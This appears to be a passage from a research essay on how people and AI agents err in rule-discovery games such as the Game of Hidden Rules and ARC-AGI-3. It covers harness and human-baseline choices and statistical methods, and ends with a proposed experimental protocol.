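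People also stop testing before they have enough evidence. Li and colleagues saw this in Model Auditor, a Learn2Play Bench game in which the player probes an unfamiliar machine and then predicts its outputs. The machine changes every episode. Of the two human players with the highest peak scores, one made 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 probes over five episodes, and the other made 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the players were tired, frustrated or overconfident.

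In the games whose layout stays fixed, the best human players varied their play more than agents running on Opus 5. The similarity between one episode's actions and the next averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for the agents, where 1 means identical sequences. After a drop in score, people reached a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and the agents 52 times out of 238 (22%). Both comparisons are weak evidence. One of the agents remembers nothing between episodes, so it cannot detect that it is repeating itself. The difference in recovery would arise by chance about one time in eight if all the observations were independent, and the evidence is weaker than that because many of them come from the same player or run.

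### Weight-updating agents: random moves, new cells and overwritten rules

DQN makes some errors because it explores by choosing moves at random. Its exploration schedule adds up to about 200 random moves per run, nearly all of them at the start. Under a rule where a blind guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, the game would reject about 140 of these moves. That is nearly half of the 305 errors in the example run that Pulick and colleagues describe. Removing the randomness would have prevented fewer than 140 errors, though, because an untrained network's preferred moves are no better than random ones.

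REINFORCE samples every move at random from its policy, so it can keep making such errors long after it has mostly learned the rule. Three errors in 150 boards is about one in 450 moves. An agent that still gives wrong moves a total probability of 1% would make about 14 errors over those boards and count as not having converged, even though its most probable move is always right.

A second kind of error comes from learning the same fact again for each cell. Consider the idealised learner that shares nothing between cells, facing a shape rule. On any board, a given cell holds a given shape with probability 1/16, so after 20 boards the share of combinations it has never met is

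$$\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{20} \approx 0.275$$

On board 21, two or three of the nine pieces will therefore be new to the agent, and it will make nearly four errors on them. A person who had placed dozens of stars correctly would make none. An experimenter can check any agent for this pattern by comparing its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar combinations of shape and cell. The poor results on the unused half of the checkerboard were an extreme case of this pattern.

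Agents of this kind can also appear to persist with an old rule, like Milner's patients, only because their stored values change slowly. Suppose a simple learner stores one value per bucket, with a learning rate of 0.1. The previously correct bucket has a value of 0 and the others have values of −0.9. If the experimenter changes the rule, each refusal moves the old bucket's value a tenth of the way towards −1, and the learner needs 22 refusals before that bucket stops being its first choice. Masking refused moves spreads these errors over more turns, because the mask lifts each time the game accepts a move.

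Later training can also destroy what an agent learned earlier. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it forgot how to add one, because both skills depended on the same weights. This effect is called catastrophic interference, and people seldom forget in this way.

Something similar may have happened when *Witness* trained its 27-billion-parameter model on 22 games at once. Between the 10th and 30th rounds, the average number of levels completed fell from 6.4 to 3.8 on one game and from 4.3 to 2.4 on another, but rose slightly on a third. Interference between games would explain this, but so would other instability in training.

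### Language models as experimenters

A language-model agent can state its hypothesis before each test, which makes its errors easier to classify. Early studies found that these agents often gather too little evidence. In 2025, Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson had several models play Little Alchemy 2, a game of combining elements to discover new ones. Every model except o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, discovered fewer elements than people did.

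Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave 11 models a version of Wason's task with new rules. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 turns. It stated its current guess before every test, and a program checked whether the proposed numbers fitted that guess (a positive test) or not (a negative test). The success rate ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases the models made well under one negative test for every two positive ones. The ratio of negative to positive tests was 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the 1.79 that Wason recorded for students who were right first time.

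Models that made more negative tests succeeded more often, but extended reasoning must also help in some other way. Switching it on raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two remedies from research on people. In the first, they told the model to build a test that was opposite to the last one in some respect. In the second, they used Tweney's method, presenting the rule and its complement as two rules, DAX and MED. With these prompts, the average success rate of the six reasoning models rose from 42% to 56%. For the five models without extended reasoning, the first remedy raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%, perhaps because these models had to track two rules without extended reasoning.

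These models are now old. On the same task, *Witness* found that Qwen3.8-27B made about as many negative tests as positive ones before any special training. None of the 11 models had a ratio that high without the prompts.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used words instead of numbers. A model might see three unusual animals, all vertebrates, and have to discover that the rule is "animals". It had 20 turns to propose other sets of three and announce the rule. GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of 12 models, found 75% of the rules, and 27% of its tests were positive. The models without extended reasoning found at most 41%, and about 66% to 82% of their tests were positive.

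Negative tests work better in these games by design, because the opening examples suggest a rule narrower than the true one. The result therefore supports Klayman and Ha's analysis of that situation but does not show that models should always test this way. In failed games, the models more often held hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the true rule. They also guessed rules about the words' spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of its failed games. Failed games last longer and leave room for more guesses, which may explain part of the link between spelling guesses and failure.

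Wrong feedback, rather than the player, may have caused some of the errors. Each model also supplied the feedback, in a separate role, and a human check found that most models did this with 85% to 95% accuracy. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that wrong feedback had a negligible effect on success, but they checked only one test and one announcement per game. If one answer in ten is wrong, about 80% of games with 15 tests will contain at least one wrong answer. Most of the games they classed as free of feedback errors could therefore have contained some, which would hide any effect.

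### What replays of puzzle games show

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from two models that each scored under 1%. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The models' most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never figured out how to use the two together to reproduce the target picture. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for known ones such as Breakout or Tetris and wasted actions on tests suited to those games.

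A third failure was winning a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of a game in 37 actions while acting on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept to its theory and never recovered. Early levels give weak evidence of understanding because the designers deliberately made them easy. *ARC-AGI-3* puts a random player's chance of winning the opening level of one game at 1 in 355.

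Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory, often a false one, and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and was more likely to mention the right one, but did not commit to it. In a game about reflection, it named the mirror effect and then considered Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's explanations come from a separate test mode that asked for more description, so they may not match its reasoning in the scored runs.

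Forgetting could also explain GPT-5.5's indecision, since the standard harness carries forward a model's notes but not its private reasoning. OpenAI found that this forced a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to interpret the game from scratch each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With the adapted harness, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text. Opus 4.7 also played in the standard harness but still committed early, so lost memory cannot explain the whole difference between it and GPT-5.5.

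Memory that keeps conclusions without their evidence causes the opposite problem. In GemForge, a game about combining ingredients, Li and colleagues tested an agent that rewrites its own instructions between episodes. The agent had tried only one combination of higher-tier gems, jade with opal, and that combination had failed. By the fifth episode, the instructions banned all combinations of gems from the second and third tiers. The agent scored 83 points out of a possible 791 in that episode, the same as in the previous two. *Witness* likewise reported that a 9-billion-parameter model kept most of the low-level rules it had written down, while a 27-billion-parameter model learned during training to keep fewer.

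A learner can seem to infer the wrong rule when it has actually misread the board. *Witness* usually describes its boards in text. Replacing the text with a raw grid of pixel values, while keeping the hidden rules the same, cut Opus-4.8's score from 22.8 to 11.0 and Kimi-K3's from 24.6 to 8.7, but barely changed Opus-5's (30.6 to 30.3).

Some mistakes happen after the learner knows the rule. In Haunted Inn, where the player must find safe rooms for a series of guests, an agent running on Opus 5 had written down the relevant taboos but gave each guest the first safe room available, leaving none for the last guest. In the next episode, it saved rooms for the guests with fewer options. In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues found a simpler case in which one of Google's Gemma 2 models had to follow a stated formula for choosing among options with unknown rewards. The model usually calculated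 the formula correctly, but then often picked whichever option had given the best rewards so far instead.

### Giving the learner the rule

An experimenter can separate failures to discover the rule from failures to apply it by running the same games twice, once with the rule hidden and once with the rule in the prompt. Errors that disappear when the rule is given came from not knowing it, and those that remain have another cause.

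Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro text explaining how each game in DiG-bench worked and how to win, but no advice on strategy. The model won 69 of the 70 games with these rules, compared with 18 without them. In the one game it still lost, it cleared seven of eight levels, up from two. It also almost stopped using the sandbox for free experiments, which fits the idea that it had been using the sandbox to look for rules.

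A longer prompt might help for reasons unrelated to the rules, so *Witness* also tested a prompt of general advice. Both prompts explained what each action did. The last column of the table gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that the rule prompt closed. The gap is measured from the score with general advice or, for DiG-bench, with no extra prompt.

| Model and test | No extra text | General advice | Rules given | Share of shortfall removed |
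|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, DiG-bench (games won out of 70) | 18 | | 69 | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra, *Witness* (score out of 100) | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 96% |
| Opus-5, *Witness* | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after ten rounds of training, *Witness* | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 34% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, *Witness* | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 1% |

With general advice alone, Opus-5 cleared all five levels in 34 of 40 runs, and with the rules it did so in all 40. Much of its improvement from being given the rules therefore came from using fewer actions, since it no longer had to experiment. Its main problem on these games was the number of actions it took to discover the rules.

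The untrained Qwen3.8-27B gained 2.1 points, but it also gained 1.1 points with general advice. The remaining point is well within the variation between runs. A model that cannot use a rule it already has will score badly whether or not it can find rules, so this test is a poor measure of its ability to find them.

After training, the same model could use the rules much better, but its output limit held it back. With the rules in the prompt, 57% of its calls ended without a plan, up from 2%, because it reasoned about the rules until it reached that limit. The harness makes a random move whenever a plan is missing, so some of the failures that look like poor execution were random moves, and a higher limit might remove them.

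A GOHR condition in which people are told the rule before they play would measure their lapses directly. If a player understands the Shape Match rule, any move the game refuses must be a slip.

### Whether two learners fail on the same items

When researchers don't know why two learners make errors, they can still check whether the learners fail on the same items. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. The measure applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two judges, to which items each learner got right or wrong.

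Two accurate learners will agree on most items by chance, simply because both are usually right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Kappa compares the observed agreement with this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 1 when the learners fail on exactly the same items, 0 when their failures overlap as much as they would by chance, and negative when they overlap less.

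Suppose a person and an agent each solve 80 of 100 puzzles. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of them. If they agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.19. They then both solve 67 puzzles and both fail 7, and each fails 13 that the other solves. By chance they would share 4 failures on average. Sharing 7 is weak evidence that they find the same puzzles hard, because learners with unrelated errors would share at least 7 about 6% of the time.

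A difference in accuracy can also produce a low kappa. If one learner solves 95 of 100 puzzles and the other solves 60, kappa cannot exceed 0.15, even when the weaker learner fails every puzzle that the stronger one fails. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that such gaps partly explain why earlier studies found little consistency between people and networks. It also attributes some very high consistency values between networks to a shared bias towards certain answers, which the procedure for reading out their decisions introduced.

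Kappa ignores which wrong answer each learner gave, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. In card sorting, if the correct rule is shape, a person who still sorts by colour and one who has moved on to number would count as agreeing because both are wrong. Kappa also requires both learners to face the same items. In the GOHR, each player's moves create different boards, so the items would have to be whole rules or a fixed set of test boards shown after learning.

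### Telling assisted from unassisted players

Kappa does not measure the order of errors, which may also be informative. A player testing ideas might alternate between success and failure, while one who has found the rule should have long runs of success. Mathew and colleagues tested whether the order could reveal which human players had help. In their two-player games, one side could receive suggestions from a program whose chance of being wrong halved after every 4, 8, 12 or 16 suggestions.

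They reduced each player's game to a string of accepted and denied moves. From training games, they estimated the probability that the next move succeeds, given the result of the previous move and the player's success rate so far, separately for assisted and unassisted players. A new player's score is the sum, over all moves, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} \ln \frac{P(o_t \mid o_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, \text{assisted})}{P(o_t \mid o_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, \text{unassisted})}$$

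Here o is the outcome of a move and s is the success rate so far, grouped into four ranges. If assisted players succeed 80% of the time in some situation and unassisted players 65%, an accepted move adds 0.21 to the score and a denied one subtracts 0.56. The classifier labels a player as assisted if the total is above zero.

| Suggestions needed to halve the helper's errors | Accuracy on test games | Accuracy of always answering "assisted" | Assisted players labelled assisted | Unassisted players labelled assisted |
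|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.5% | 90.3% | 27 of 28 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 34 of 40 | 5 of 11 |
| 12 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 18 of 32 | 8 of 22 |
| 16 | 65.5% | 56.9% | 20 of 33 | 7 of 25 |

The classifier's accuracy of 93.5% is only slightly better than the 90.3% it would have scored by always answering "assisted", because 28 of the 31 players in that test had help. In two of the four settings, it was no more accurate than always giving that answer. It did detect some difference, since in every setting it labelled assisted players as assisted more often than it did unassisted players, but the smallest group of unassisted players had only three members.

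The classifier may also be detecting how often players succeed rather than what kinds of mistakes they make. Good suggestions produce more accepted moves, which raise the score regardless of their order. A stricter test would compare assisted and unassisted players with equal success rates. The strings also leave out the pieces, the buckets and the time taken, so they can't be used to tell a careful test from a slip. Mathew and colleagues applied the method only to human players, with and without help, and it has not yet been shown to distinguish a person from an agent by the order of their errors.

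## How to design a fair comparison

When a person and an agent make different errors, the cause may be how they learn or how the experimenter tested them. In the 2022 experiment, people had no record of their earlier moves, while the agents received their last six accepted moves with every new board. An experimenter has to rule out such differences in the test before drawing conclusions about the learners. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced the same problem.

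### What a learner knows and what it shows

Linguists distinguish what a speaker knows (competence) from what the speaker does with that knowledge (performance). A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the right form. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines.

Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats. Their poor motor control hides what they know. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers never learns to speak, perhaps only because its vocal tract is wrong for English. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which suggests a real difference from human children in the ability to learn language.

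Firestone describes three ways to make such tests fair, each with a case from image recognition:

- **Limit the machine like a person.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network mislabel it. When researchers required the changes to work on networks that saw the picture through a simulated retina, the altered pictures also misled people who saw them briefly.
- **Limit the person like a machine.** Networks label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
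- **Give each learner its own version of the task.** People's ability to recognise an object from a small patch of a picture collapses at a certain patch size, while networks seemed to decline gradually. The researchers had chosen patches that suited people. With patches that suited networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

Mathew and colleagues made the last kind of adjustment when they gave their agents lists of objects, since people can see at a glance that two pieces are both stars. Dubey and colleagues did the reverse by hiding familiar cues from human players.

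The distinction could also become an excuse for any failure, because a defender can always suggest some constraint that hid the knowledge. We can test the excuse by removing the constraint and seeing whether the difference shrinks. Sometimes it does not, as when nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The researchers ruled out eyesight as an explanation, and the networks had only two answers to choose from, so Firestone accepts this as a deep difference.

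### Human standards that are too high or too low

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics often judge machines against an inflated picture of people, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". A common criticism is that machines need too much data. For example, the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life.

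In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner replies that such counts leave out much of what people learn from. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 separate images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, even though this seems like one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner puts the fair count in the tens of thousands.

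DQN trains on each stored move hundreds of times, and a person can go over an old move in their head. How to count these views and replays is debatable, but a GOHR study should treat both learners alike, either by counting new moves for both or by trying to count rehearsals for both.

A careless human test can also set the standard too low. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, describe a claim that a program had beaten people at classifying images, when it had been compared with only one human annotator. Other reports left out how many people took part or how much they varied. Cowley and colleagues recommend designing the test around the differences between people and algorithms, giving both the same trials, and following normal practice in psychology. That practice includes running a pilot study, checking that participants are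 paying attention, and randomizing the order of trials.

In the GOHR study, Pulick and colleagues departed slightly from the second of these recommendations. They made sure that every board a person saw had at least one piece of each shape and colour, but they did not do this for the agents. If the software drew each piece's shape independently, about 29% of the agents' nine-piece boards lacked at least one shape. A simple fix is to generate one list of boards and use it for every person and agent.

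### When equal conditions are the wrong aim

Someone choosing between a person and an agent for a job may not care why one does better. For that purpose, a test is misleading if it takes away aids they will have at work, such as the agent's perfect log of its moves or the person's notebook. Making the conditions fully equal would also be absurd in some cases. For example, an experimenter could show people the 288 zeros and ones that encode a GOHR board, but would find out little about how people learn rules.

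An experimenter therefore has to decide which question to ask before equalising anything. The experimenter should remove differences in memory, eyesight and controls when testing whether two learners infer rules differently, but should give each learner the tools it would really have when predicting which will do better in use. The two tests can give opposite results, and both can be correct.

### Experience, instructions and pay

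Pulick and colleagues recruited people who had never played the GOHR and started every agent without any training to match them. Both groups were new to the game, but their general experience was still unequal, since only the people knew what a clock is. No starting point would make a person and a random network equally experienced. But an experimenter can vary familiarity within each group, as the team proposes to do by comparing the clockwise rule with other four-step orders.

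Instructions are easier to match. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and models received the same short prompt and a list of available actions, and that neither group was told it was taking an ARC Prize test.

The incentives matched the score less well. ARC-AGI-3 scores players by the number of actions they take, but its testers had 90 minutes for a series of games and earned $5 for each one they solved, however many actions they took. This gave them a reason to click quickly and see what happened, whereas models have no time limit. People might use fewer actions if each one cost them money, so the human baseline may understate how efficient they can be. Some testers also responded to the pay by abandoning hard games and rushing through easier ones, and the ARC Prize Foundation excluded their sessions.

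Human players in the GOHR could earn up to a dollar more by playing well, while the agents received a penalty for every refused move. To match these incentives more closely, researchers could tell people that each refused move deducts a fixed amount and show them the running total.

### What each learner can see and remember

The GOHR's agents had more help with memory than its human players, who had only the check marks on cleared pieces and their own memory. The two agents also had different amounts of help, since only DQN had a mask to keep it from repeating refused moves.

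This matters most for the surprising result that looser sequences were harder for people. People may have struggled because free moves produce little useful feedback, or because they lost track of a four-step cycle. Giving half the players a log of all their moves would test the memory explanation. If the log removed the difficulty, that would show that memory was the problem.

Tools raise the same issue for language models. In one extra test, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers, planners and programs to check its predictions. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so the result reflects the model and its tools together.

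### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's report of July 2026 gives the clearest case of a test condition changing a result. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own, where OpenAI had turned on two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

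OpenAI argued that the official harness tested the model under settings nobody uses. The company trains its models to reason privately before they act, and its products keep that reasoning in the conversation. OpenAI recommended comparing models under settings that match real use.

ARC Prize wanted a standard harness partly to make scores comparable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it replied to OpenAI that official scores use the same approach for every company, without provider-specific settings. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that a harness can contain much of its designers' intelligence, and that a truly general system should not need such help with a new task. ARC Prize compares its official test to a person walking into the testing centre with no preparation. It also expects the best general ideas from outside harnesses to become part of the models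 themselves, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

The Foundation supports this with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Foundation concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. However, neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the example shows only that the harness transferred to one new game and failed on another. This is too weak to establish the Foundation's conclusion.

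Both sides have a good case because they were asking different questions. A common harness is better for ranking models under the same conditions, though it isn't neutral if it discards something that only some companies' models rely on. For comparing models with people, keeping the model's reasoning is closer to how people play, because a person doesn't forget their plan after every click. But a harness that supplies strategies for this kind of game gives the model help that the human testers never had.

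OpenAI changed two settings in its comparison but published a score only for both changes together, so nobody can tell from that score how much each contributed. Four runs would settle this: neither change, each one alone, and both.

By September, ARC Prize had decided to report both conditions side by side, and its testing policy now defines them as the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The results for GPT-6 Astra show why one condition is not enough. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. If a researcher had used only one harness, their conclusion about how much reasoning effort matters on these games would have depended on which one they chose.

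### Which person to compare with

ARC-AGI-3 originally compared agents with the second-best human player. ARC Prize changed this after finding a level where an early choice, made without enough information, could rule out the best route. If one lucky player set the baseline, everyone who chose differently scored lower. The new baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people did.

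Suppose five people complete a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions. The old baseline is 15 and the new one is 20. The score squares the ratio of baseline to actions, so an agent that takes 30 actions scores 25% under the old baseline and 44% under the new one.

At the same time, ARC Prize raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game. It says the net effect of both changes is about half a percentage point for people and AI. That is negligible for a person but large relative to the scores of frontier models, which were below 1% in March 2026.

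The change also has less effect on the hardest levels than it seems to. When only two or three people complete a level, the median player is the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people reached the end, so if both baselines rank players level by level, the last level, which carries the most weight in the score, kept its old baseline.

A median of finishers is still a demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. "Humans can solve 100%" means that at least two people solved each game, but of the 342 human plays of the public games in ARC Prize's records, 145 (42%) ended in a solution. Buckner's warning about inflated human standards applies here, though the Foundation states its rule openly and publishes the replays.

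Other benchmarks choose differently. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness for visual games, brings together several human references:

| Benchmark | People tested | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | About ten members of the public per game | Median of those who completed the level |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Median score of those who played the game |
| Baby Vision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Average accuracy |

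An agent at "human level" on one of these might be well above or below it on another. A study can avoid much of this problem by publishing the full distribution of human results and reporting where the agent falls in it, such as "faster than 70% of all players, counting those who never finished".

### When to stop and whom to leave out

People in the 2022 experiment could leave a rule after three boards, whereas DQN always played 4,000. The option to leave is a bigger problem than the difference in length. If struggling players leave early, the data omit most of the late successes they might have had, but the bias is reversed if players leave early out of boredom after finding the rule.

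ARC-AGI-3 stops people and agents by different rules. A person has a hard limit of 30 minutes, while an agent can take up to five times the human number of actions on each level. The Foundation counts a human session as an attempt only if it lasts more than 30 actions. A person who gives up after 25 actions is therefore left out of the human data, but a model that does the same scores 0.

Exclusions can be just as uneven. Pulick and colleagues removed only five people for making no effort, but their sample included only players who had completed all three assigned rules, and the consent form said that the team would not keep partial data. Anyone who gave up on the first rule is therefore missing. The team kept all of the agents' runs, including those that never converged. If more people quit on hard rules, those rules look easier for people than they were.

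Another of the team's exclusions is easier to defend because it removes only a difference in controls. They ignored cases where a person picked up a piece but did not bring it to a bucket, treating these as slips of the hand. The agents cannot make such slips because they choose a piece and a bucket in one step.

### Practice that the count leaves out

The agents in the 2023 comparison started each run from random weights, but Pulick and colleagues had already tuned the agents' designs. They tried 20 encodings with 20 runs each, which took 400 trial runs per rule for each algorithm, compared with 50 in the main results. If the trial runs were as long as the main ones, DQN played 1.6 million boards of each rule before the main runs began, not including the search for settings.

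The researchers used the tuning boards to learn which design suited these rules, then tested the agents on the same rules. The agents carried no weights over from those boards, so the boards were not experience in the ordinary sense. It would be fairer to tune the agents on one set of rules, freeze every setting, and test them on another set. The report should also state how many boards the tuning took.

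For language models, the equivalent risk is that the test was in the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes between preparing a system for particular public games and training it on thousands of similar games without using any of the real ones. Private games prevent the first but only partly prevent the second. ARC-AGI-3 has 110 private games and 25 public ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

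The GOHR's rules, software and papers are all public, so a language model is more likely to have seen them in training. It may have read, for example, that stars go in the top-left bucket. An experimenter can easily avoid this problem by drawing new rules at random from a large family after the model's training has ended.

### One measure, with unfinished learners kept in

The 2023 comparison measured people by m*, which depends on a streak of ten correct moves, and agents by their total errors. A common measure has to suit both people who play a dozen boards and agents that play hundreds. It should also not reward lucky guesses on looser rules, which m* does. Counting the boards a learner plays before reaching a fixed standard meets both needs if the standard is strict enough.

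Some learners will never reach the standard. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses what is known about them: they had not mastered the rule by the time they stopped. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of learners who have still not mastered the rule after board t is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

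where n_i is the number still playing without mastery at board i and d_i is the number who master the rule on it.

Suppose ten people play. Two master the rule on board 2 and two on board 3. Three others then leave. Of the remaining three, one masters the rule on board 5, one leaves after that board, and one plays to board 7 without success. The estimated share who have not yet mastered the rule is 0.8 after board 2, 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6 after board 3, and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 after board 5, so about 60% of people would master it within seven boards. Counting the four who left as failures would give 50%, and dropping them would give five out of six, or 83%.

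The estimate of 60% assumes that the people who left would have done as well as those who stayed. The same data can't show whether this is true. It is safer to have everyone play the same number of boards and to pay them for doing so.

### Intervals over people, seeds and rules

A result can vary because of the people who took part, the random seeds that set an agent's starting weights, and the rules the experimenter chose. Most studies report only the first two. But a claim about "sequence rules" is a claim about rules nobody has tested yet, so the choice of rules adds uncertainty too. If results vary between rules with a standard deviation of σ_r, and between learners on the same rule with σ_l, the standard error of the average over R rules with n learners each is

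$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_l^2}{R\,n}}$$

With σ_r = 2 boards and σ_l = 4, testing 25 people on each of 4 rules gives a standard error of 1.08 boards. Quadrupling the number of people only reduces it to 1.02, while spreading the original 100 people over 20 rules, with 5 on each, reduces it to 0.60. Adding seeds has the same limit as adding people. Fifty runs of DQN give a precise result for DQN with the settings used, but they provide little evidence about other reinforcement-learning agents.

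### Testing the difference between differences

Pulick and colleagues tested the effect of rule structure separately for people and for each algorithm, then compared which results were significant. This can mislead. Suppose people and agents both take 1.5 times as long to learn a looser rule, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.5 for people and 1.3 to 1.7 for agents. The estimated effects are identical, but only the agents' result is significant. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned in 2006 that the difference between a significant and a non-significant result may not itself be significant.

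An interaction test compares the two effects directly. If T is the typical number of boards to mastery, the quantity of interest is a ratio of ratios:

$$\frac{T_{\text{people, looser}} \,/\, T_{\text{people, base}}}{T_{\text{agent, looser}} \,/\, T_{\text{agent, base}}}$$

A value of 1 means loosening the rule affects both learners equally, and the interval around the estimate shows how far from 1 the true value could be.

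Whose increase is larger can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If people go from 3 boards to 6 and an agent goes from 300 to 450, the agent's increase is larger as a difference (150 boards compared with 3), but the people's is larger as a ratio (2 compared with 1.5). The experimenter has to choose a scale in advance, and ratios make more sense when one learner needs a hundred times as many boards as the other. The reversals that Bier and colleagues proposed looking for avoid this problem because they hold whichever scale is used.

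### A protocol for the Game of Hidden Rules

The following study would retest the 2023 comparison's most interesting claim, that loosening a sequence rule makes it harder for people and easier for agents. Researchers would fix everything below before the first participant plays.

**Rules.** The base rules are repeating sequences of four buckets, such as bottom right, top left, bottom left, top left. The looser version of each accepts any bucket on the second and fourth moves:

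```
Base               Looser
(1, *, *, *, 2)    (1, *, *, *, 2)
(1, *, *, *, 0)    (1, *, *, *, [0,1,2,3])
(1, *, *, *, 3)    (1, *, *, *, 3)
(1, *, *, *, 0)    (1, *, *, *, [0,1,2,3])
```

The first and third buckets must differ, because otherwise the looser version would repeat after two moves instead of four. That leaves 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 192 sequences. The experimenter draws 12 of them at random and adds the looser version of each, which makes 24 rules. Few of these rules will match a familiar pattern, and the result will apply to four-step sequences in general.

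**Learners.** Twenty people play each rule, and each person plays only one, for a total of 480 people. The weight-updating agent is a network that reads the board as a list of pieces, as in Mathew and colleagues, and it has 50 runs per rule. A language model with fixed weights plays each rule 20 times, starting each run with no record of earlier ones.

| Choice | What the study does |
|---|---|
| Boards | Everyone draws on one list of eight-piece boards, so that two full cycles fit on each board |
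| Length | People and the language model play exactly 12 boards; the weight-updating agent plays 500 |
| Instructions | People and the language model read the same text, which does not name the game |
| Incentive | People get fixed pay for finishing and lose a small, stated part of a bonus for each refusal; the agent's reward is −1 |
| Tuning | The team chooses all settings on three-step and five-step sequences, publishes the number of boards used, and freezes the settings before drawing the 12 test sequences |
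| Attention check | People and the language model first play one board with the rule stated; more than four refusals leads to exclusion |
| Dropouts | People who leave early stay in the analysis up to their last board |
| Reporting | The team publishes every run, and the results both with and without exclusions |

The 2022 players finished 9 to 21 boards in about 20 minutes, so 12 boards should take 11 to 27 minutes. A pilot with 30 people on the tuning rules would test this estimate. If fewer than half of them master a base rule in 12 boards, the main study should use 18 boards. The board with a stated rule also measures how often people make mistakes when they know what to do.

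**Memory.** Half of the people see a log of all their moves, accepted and refused, and half do not. The weight-updating agent's input includes refused moves in half of its runs. The language model plays half of its runs in a harness that keeps its reasoning and half in one that keeps only its notes. These three changes are not equivalent, so the study reports each one separately.

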